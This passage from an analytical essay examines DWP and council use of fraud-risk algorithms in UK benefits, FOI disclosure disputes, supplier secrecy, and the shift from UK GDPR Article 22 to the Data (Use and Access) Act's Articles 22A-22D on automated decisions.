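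The tribunal also found that the unit took no decisions "solely by machine learning or artificial intelligence", because staff check what the software flags. This supports the DWP's usual description of its tools, but the tribunal was deciding what the public could read and did not need to test how thorough those checks were. It added that the DWP does not process data "with reference to protected characteristics", though this does not rule out uneven results like those the department has since reported for age. The ruling sets no precedent for later requests, and there is no sign of a further appeal.

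Hurfurt brought the appeal, and the DWP was defending a decision in its favour, although Big Brother Watch's July 2025 press release said that the department "went to court" to keep details secret. Hurfurt also told the mySociety audience that the DWP had raised national security arguments, which he called "a complete nonsense", but the tribunal decided the case on crime prevention alone.

### How the DWP treats other requests

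Hurfurt's partial success was common. For *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK*, Currie and Spring collected 51 requests about automated fraud detection sent to the DWP since 2018. The department answered 7 in full and 24 in part, refused 16, and said it held no information for 4. It cited crime prevention in most refusals. The sample covers only requests made through mySociety's website, and Currie and Spring thank Hurfurt for his support, so the study is not fully independent of his campaign. However, the replies are public, so anyone can check the counts.

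The inconsistencies damage the DWP more than the totals do. The department refused two people the DPIA on the Advances model but released it to two others who challenged the refusal. After completing a fairness analysis in February 2024, it twice refused requests for that kind of document, then released the analysis to someone else in August. An FOI release is legally a release to the whole world, so if the analysis was too useful to fraudsters to give to the first two requesters, it was also too useful to give to the third. The tribunal noted that the DWP keeps no register of its FOI disclosures, which may explain some of the inconsistency.

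Currie and Spring found that the DWP cited the ICO's ruling against Hurfurt to justify redacting the DPIA on the Advances model for a later requester. The DWP afterwards gave someone else a much less redacted version.

Currie told the mySociety audience that the DWP released lightly redacted DPIAs until about 2020 and heavily redacted ones afterwards. When Hurfurt asked about the General Matching Service, which compares benefit records with other data, the department refused him new versions of documents it had published a few years before. He attributes the change partly to bad press. If he is right, a register that relies on goodwill will be least informative about the most controversial tools.

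A request can also fail because of cost. Solicitors Journal's *Lotz v Information Commissioner* covers a 2026 case about the algorithm that sets the order in which the DWP tells people to move to Universal Credit. The tribunal found that the department held more information, but that supplying it would exceed the legal cost limit. This limit does not apply to ATRS records, because a department has to write only one for each tool. Currie and Spring recommend that the DWP use the ATRS to publish the documents it has already released piecemeal.

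### Buying a score without knowing what is in it

Hurfurt spent much of his mySociety talk on procurement, which he thinks people overlook. DWP staff built the Advances model, but councils and police forces usually buy their tools. Xantura gave councils a list of characteristics it used to score claimants, but said the list was incomplete because a full one might reveal its trade secrets. It did not tell councils the weights either, so an officer who demanded original documents from a "high risk" claimant could not have explained the score.

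This is why Hurfurt insists that a council cannot delegate its equality duty. He is right, although a council could have learned a good deal without examining the model itself. Application forms gave the claimant's age and gender, so the council could have compared scores between groups and checked how often a high score led to a correction.

Many councils lacked the staff to do this. Hurfurt says they relied on Xantura for technical knowledge, and Williams reported that some passed Big Brother Watch's questions on to their suppliers. Hurfurt found a similar weakness at Essex Police, which bought facial recognition software from the Israeli firm Corsight. He says the force's equality assessment cited tests of a different company's algorithm.

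Secrecy also makes it harder for future buyers to judge whether a product works. Xantura's technology could reportedly save a council £127,000 a year. But one council found that risk scoring had "yet to realise most of its predicted financial efficiencies", and about 30 authorities dropped RBV in the four years to 2021.

Hurfurt called the FOI exemption for commercial interests "legitimate" and said that ruining a company by publishing its trade secrets is probably not in the public interest. He still wants to change the law so that suppliers cannot withhold information from the public body itself, but the only remedy he suggests, tentatively, is giving the ICO powers to inspect.

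Contracts could solve part of the problem. A supplier can show a council its factors and weights in confidence, and the commercial exemption would offer some protection if anyone later asked for them. Central government already expects departments to tell bidders about the ATRS in their tender documents. Councils could do the same and add a right to test the software. Small councils would have little bargaining power on their own, so this would probably need a standard contract that many of them used.

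### What would help a fraudster

The DWP built the Advances model itself, so commercial secrecy hardly explains the gaps in the model's record. The department's main objection to disclosure is that it helps people cheat. In November 2022 Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, which scrutinises government spending, warned that secrecy about data analytics "risks eroding public trust in the benefit system" and recommended that the DWP report to Parliament every year.

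The Public Law Project thought this too weak. It wanted a legal duty of transparency across the public sector and asked the DWP to tell people when a tool had affected a decision about them. It also wanted the department to release training data and a working copy of each tool.

An annual report can contain very little information about an algorithm. The DWP stated in one that its fairness analysis raised no "immediate concerns" and withheld the results because they would "allow fraudsters to understand how the model operates", according to the Public Law Project's *DWP’s annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered*. But publishing a working copy of a fraud model would let a gang test invented claims until one passed. Between these extremes, the risk of disclosure depends on what a fraudster could do with each fact.

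The existence and purpose of a permanent model are fairly safe to publish. The tribunal accepted that criminals might move elsewhere if they learned of a new anti-fraud initiative. That is a good reason to keep a short operation secret, but a poor one for hiding a model that screens advance requests year after year. DWP witnesses acknowledged that publicity might deter some individuals, though they expected organised gangs to adapt.

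Publishing the share of flagged requests that turn out to be genuine would let the public see how often the model flags honest people, and would give fraudsters almost no help in avoiding a flag. Publishing the share of frauds that the model misses is riskier, because a gang could use it to estimate its chances of success. The DWP gives neither figure in its ATRS record.

Publishing bias tests is riskier than campaigners tend to admit. The DWP's results show that its model refers UK nationals less often than other applicants, so a fraudster could invent a claimant who is a UK national to reduce the chance of referral. The DWP published these results in July 2025, after years of withholding such analyses. It also promised to retrain the model, which should make the old figures less useful to anyone trying to evade it.

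The case for secrecy is strongest for a tool's exact inputs, weights and thresholds, and the official ATRS guidance accepts this for fraud tools. The same guidance warns that "obscurity is a weak cyber security defence" and suggests that departments can often still explain how a tool fits into a decision. It is much harder to see why the DWP withholds how often it uses the Advances model. It already publishes the number of advances it paid, 1.4 million in 2024–25, and a fraudster would gain little from knowing how many requests the model had scored.

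## Human review, Article 22 and the government's plans for AI

Claimants can learn from a public register that a tool exists, but the register doesn't require anyone to review their cases. Until February 2026, the main data protection rule on human review was Article 22 of the UK GDPR, which gave people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. A body could still automate such a decision if the person had explicitly consented, if it was necessary for a contract with the person, or if a law authorised it and protected the person's interests.

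Public bodies could most easily use Article 22's exception for decisions authorised by law. Section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 lets a computer make benefit decisions as long as an officer is responsible for running it, so Article 22 was never much of an obstacle to automation at the DWP. But under section 14 of the Data Protection Act 2018, a body that relied on this exception had to tell the person in writing, as soon as it reasonably could, that the decision was solely automated. The person then had a month to ask it to reconsider or to take a new decision that was not solely automated.

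### From Article 22 to Articles 22A to 22D

The Conservative government tried to replace Article 22 through the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill, which it introduced in 2022 and again, in revised form, in March 2023. The Bill fell when Parliament dissolved for the 2024 general election. In October 2024 the new Labour government published the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which had much the same clause on automated decisions.

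Labour had been less supportive of that clause in opposition. The Public Law Project reminded MPs that Baroness Jones of Whitchurch had tabled an amendment to the Conservative Bill that would have required a human reviewer to have training, competence and "authority to alter the decision". She then led the Labour Bill through the Lords as a minister, and Parliament passed it in June 2025 without any such requirements.

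The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles:

- **Article 22A** defines the terms. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision", and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision depends on profiling.
- **Article 22B** keeps a restriction on solely automated decisions that use special category data, even in part. A body needs the person's explicit consent, or else a substantial public interest together with a contract or law that calls for the decision. The article also bars such decisions where a body relies on "recognised legitimate interests", a list of pre-approved purposes, but public bodies usually rely on other grounds.
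- **Article 22C** sets safeguards for every solely automated decision with a significant effect. The body must provide information about the decision, and must let the person make representations, "obtain human intervention" and contest the outcome.
- **Article 22D** lets ministers define by regulation what counts as meaningful human involvement or as a similarly significant effect. Both Houses of Parliament have to approve the regulations.

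These articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. The ICO published draft guidance on them on 31 March and took comments until 29 May. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) explains that the old guidance remains available until the new version is final, and that the ICO will also write a statutory code of practice on AI and ADM.

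### Were the protections "gutted"?

Hurfurt used that word at the mySociety event. The ICO instead describes the change as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance and Sets Expectations for*. Both descriptions fit the new articles, since a right to challenge a decision afterwards protects people less than a right not to be subject to it.

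The government found the old rules on automated decision-making (ADM) too complex and hoped that looser ones would encourage innovation and efficiency, according to Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect*. In a human rights memorandum, the government described its aim as "authorising ADM for all purposes" and argued that the country's economic well-being justified any interference with rights. Big Brother Watch (2025) quoted the memorandum in a February briefing to MPs, which set out the organisation's case more fully than Hurfurt has.

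The briefing's main complaint was that the Bill would reverse the default, from banning solely automated decisions with some exceptions to allowing them with some restrictions. This is correct, but the effect depends on the organisation. Lenders and employers gain a lot of freedom, while the DWP gains less because the 1998 Act already authorised it to use computers. A council that wants to automate a decision no longer needs a law authorising full automation, provided it uses only ordinary data and has another lawful basis for doing so.

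Big Brother Watch also argued that ordinary data can be a proxy for protected traits, as occupation can be for sex. The government had accepted that automated decisions can discriminate and relied on the remaining restriction on special category data to limit the risk. Yet its own equality assessment of the 2023 Bill described how this could fail. When an algorithm graded A-levels in 2020, results differed by race and sex despite officials' precautions against bias, because schools have different intakes. The Public Law Project also cited SyRI, a Dutch system that used data such as water bills and led officials to accuse innocent migrants of welfare fraud.

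Equality law protects age and sex, but neither is special category data, so the DWP's housing benefit algorithm could use both directly, without proxies, and not trigger the restriction in Article 22B. Health data does trigger it, and since many benefits depend on illness or disability, the restriction still covers a good part of the department's work.

Big Brother Watch objected to ministers' powers on the grounds that courts should interpret the law, and pointed out that MPs had last refused to approve regulations under this procedure in 1978. Hurfurt warned that ministers could exempt whole categories of decisions, perhaps including policing. The Act gives ministers slightly less power than this suggests. They cannot use their power over the safeguards to amend Article 22C, whereas the 2023 Bill would have let them vary that article's safeguards, according to Big Brother Watch (2023).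 They also cannot redefine a legal effect, so they could not declare the refusal of a benefit insignificant.

But ministers could use regulations to declare a cursory check "meaningful", and then none of the safeguards would apply to decisions that had received one, so Hurfurt is right about the practical risk. Ministers have been able to make these regulations since 19 June 2025, more than seven months before the safeguards took effect, according to the UK GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016).

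Big Brother Watch welcomed the new definition of a solely automated decision, which it had long wanted, because a decision still counts as solely automated if an official merely rubber-stamps a computer's output. However, the definition does not require anyone to involve a human. Baroness Jones told the Lords that the clause would "make sure that there is meaningful human involvement". The Public Law Project replied that a body may make a decision without any human involvement if the decision uses only ordinary data.

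### Whether people must be told

Campaigners have also warned that people may never learn that a decision about them was automated. The concern dates from the 2023 Bill, which replaced a duty to "notify" people with a duty to "provide" them with information. Big Brother Watch thought a body might meet the new duty by answering when asked, or by mentioning automation in its privacy policy. This reading became more plausible because the government said in its explanatory notes only that the safeguards might include notification "where appropriate".

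Article 22C as passed requires a body to provide information about decisions "taken in relation to the data subject". A general line in a privacy policy contains no information about a decision concerning a particular person, so it seems insufficient. The ICO takes the same view in its draft guidance, *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), which tells organisations to inform people about all solely automated decisions taken about them, including which factors contributed and whether profiling was involved. Organisations should also explain how to challenge a decision when they deliver it.

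So it is wrong to say that people need not be told. The campaigners have a stronger case about timing, because the Act repealed section 14, which explicitly required written notice as soon as reasonably practicable. The ICO can recommend prompt notice, but a court may read the article differently. A body also has a month to act on a challenge, or three months if the case is complex, which is a long time for someone waiting for help with the rent.

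Under the law enforcement rules, a body can withhold all four safeguards when this is necessary to protect an investigation, as long as a human reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. The government explained that notifying suspects could tip them off. The rules can also cover government departments when they investigate crime, so the exemption could affect benefit fraud cases.

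### A risk score under both laws

The scores that councils produced with RBV show why the definition of human involvement matters. Officers could raise a score but never lower it. Councils counted this as human involvement, but Hurfurt thinks a court would have disagreed. Claimants could not appeal against the scores, according to *Annex 2* (2020) by medConfidential, a group that campaigns on the privacy of health data.

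His argument is stronger for high scores than for low or medium ones. An officer could raise a low or medium score, and so had a little discretion. Nobody could change a high score, because there was no higher band and the rule forbade lowering it, so the councils' human involvement for those claimants was limited to someone reading the result.

Article 22 did not define "solely", although official guidance already treated decisions with only token human involvement as solely automated. A claimant could also have cited the *SCHUFA* case of December 2023, in which the EU's highest court held that a credit score could itself be a solely automated decision if a lender relied on it heavily enough. British courts may consider that ruling but don't have to follow it.

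Under the new law, the claimant could start from the definition in Article 22A. The ICO's draft guidance, in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), says the person involved should have "discretion and authority to alter the decision". A case with a high RBV score fails that test. A case with a medium score is arguable, since the officer had some authority but could use it only against the claimant.

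The councils also argued that a score is not the decision that matters. The Local Government Association, which represents English councils, said that data is "only ever used to inform decisions", according to Ropes & Gray's *Apparent profiling of benefit claimants sparks privacy concerns*. The regulator, the ICO, agreed after its inquiry into councils' algorithms. It wrote in *Addressing concerns on the use of AI by local authorities* that it understood there was "meaningful human involvement before any final decision is made on benefit entitlement".

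Both replies concern the final decision on a claim, while Hurfurt objects to the earlier decision about how much proof to demand. The ICO's new draft helps him because it treats a "decision" as any conclusion that may influence what a body does next. He would still have to show a significant effect. In *SCHUFA* a bad score could lead to the refusal of a loan, but an RBV score led to more paperwork, after which an officer judged the claim on the evidence. A challenge would probably fail if the claimant only had to find her original documents, but she would have a much better case if she lost the benefit because she couldn't produce them.

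If she won, the council would have needed one of the exceptions under the old law. If it relied on legal authority, it would also have owed her written notice and, on request, a human decision. Under the new law, if the score used only ordinary data, the council could keep scoring people automatically as long as it informed them and offered a human review.

According to Big Brother Watch, though, Xantura's model included the amount of sick pay a claimant had received as one of its factors. If a court treated that as health data, Article 22B would apply and the council would need both legal authority and a substantial public interest. The supplier could then avoid the restriction by removing that one input, which would make little noticeable difference to the claimant.

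### Covering partly automated decisions

The old Article 22 did not make councils tell claimants their RBV scores, so restoring it would not be enough to meet Hurfurt's complaint. He said that public bodies had kept their tools "ever so slightly below the legal threshold" for telling people. The Advances model would probably fall outside the old article too, because an employee decides each case the model refers, and the tribunal in Hurfurt's appeal found that the DWP's fraud unit made no decisions solely by machine.

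Both versions of the law also give public bodies an awkward incentive to use human involvement to avoid other safeguards. The ICO distinguishes human involvement, which happens before a decision takes effect, from human intervention, which a person can request afterwards. A body that provides meaningful involvement does not have to offer intervention or explain the automated part of the decision under Article 22C. A claimant can still ask the DWP to reconsider an entitlement decision and then appeal to a tribunal, however the decision was made, but has no similar appeal against being selected for a check.

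The Public Law Project wants public bodies to tell people when a tool has affected a decision or any other action concerning them, and to explain what the tool contributed. This duty would apply even when a decision was not "solely" automated. The woman in Brent would then have learned about her score without asking for her file. The DWP could fairly worry that fraudsters would submit invented claims to see which ones the model flags. Telling people only after a check has finished would reduce that risk, though a patient gang could still learn something.

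Telling people about a tool does not ensure that human review is meaningful. According to the Public Law Project, a review can be empty because the official does not understand the system, lacks the power or time to disagree with it, or suffers from automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer over one's own judgement. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London councils, likewise says that human review must be timely, competent and more than a token gesture. A law that only required a human signature on every decision would not solve these problems.

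The DWP hides the risk score from staff who check advances, which is a partial safeguard because they cannot simply defer to the model. Where staff do see a system's output, the ICO recommends monitoring how often human reviewers change decisions that people have challenged. Frequent changes suggest a faulty system. A rate near zero could mean that the system is accurate or that the reviewers are approving everything. A public body could find out which by slipping in some cases with known errors and counting how many the reviewers catch.

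### The government's plans and Hurfurt's forecast

The government was promoting AI in public services while Parliament debated the Bill. Its AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025, written by the technology investor Matt Clifford, made 50 recommendations, and ministers agreed to take all of them forward. The plan recommended that public bodies look for promising uses of AI, pilot them quickly and expand those that worked. Ministers hoped AI would bring economic growth and save officials time.

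Those aims are reasonable, and much of the work, such as summarising documents, need not involve decisions about individuals. But a plan to expand successful pilots makes it more important to measure success properly, as the DWP's experience with housing benefit reviews showed.

In August 2025 Hurfurt predicted "a massive expansion of the British state's use of automated decision making" over the next 12, 18 or 24 months, with less transparency than ever. He linked this forecast to the change in the law rather than to the plan. A month earlier, in a statement printed by Computer Weekly, he had called the DWP's continuing rollout of algorithmic tools "alarming". While the Bill was before the Lords, his colleague Silkie Carlo wrote in Big Brother Watch's *Labour's Data Bill could open the floodgates to AI* (2024) that the Bill's changes would "open the floodgates to secretive automated decision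 making in public life".

In its human rights memorandum, the government also expected the Bill to lead to more automated decisions, but "predominantly" by private organisations. The disagreement is therefore about how much the state will automate.

Evidence from 2026 does not yet settle this. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026), published in May, found that adoption of ADM was growing and that human oversight varied widely. This supports Hurfurt's view that ADM is spreading, but growth across the economy could come mostly from lenders and recruiters. The DWP's trial of an AI model for choosing Universal Credit reviews is a clearer sign of expansion within the state. But staff are to make all the decisions in that trial, so it fits Hurfurt's broad use of "automated decision" but probably not the legal definition. The growing number of public transparency records is also a poor measure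 of expansion, because departments were late in listing tools they already used.

His timetable was also too early. He said the law had just come into force, but the articles that relaxed the rules took effect only in February 2026. His 12 months ended six months later, in August 2026, and his 24 months run to August 2027. A fair test would count the solely automated decisions with significant effects that public bodies make each year and, separately, the decisions in which a score influenced an official. Departments could collect both figures.

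Hurfurt's "red line" against decisions that the state cannot explain would apply regardless of how many such decisions there are. The ICO's draft guidance already comes close to this for solely automated decisions. It says an organisation must understand the rules or factors behind a decision well enough to explain them to the person affected. A council that did not know Xantura's full list of factors could not have done that. The guidance does not cover scores that only inform an official's decision, which are the kind Hurfurt mostly investigates.

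Extending the red line to those scores would require deciding how much explanation is enough. If officials had to trace every step of a calculation, they would have to give up many complex models, including some that make fewer mistakes than simpler ones. If instead they had to name the main factors in a claimant's score and check them against her file, they could keep any model that let them do so, and the claimant would have something specific to dispute.
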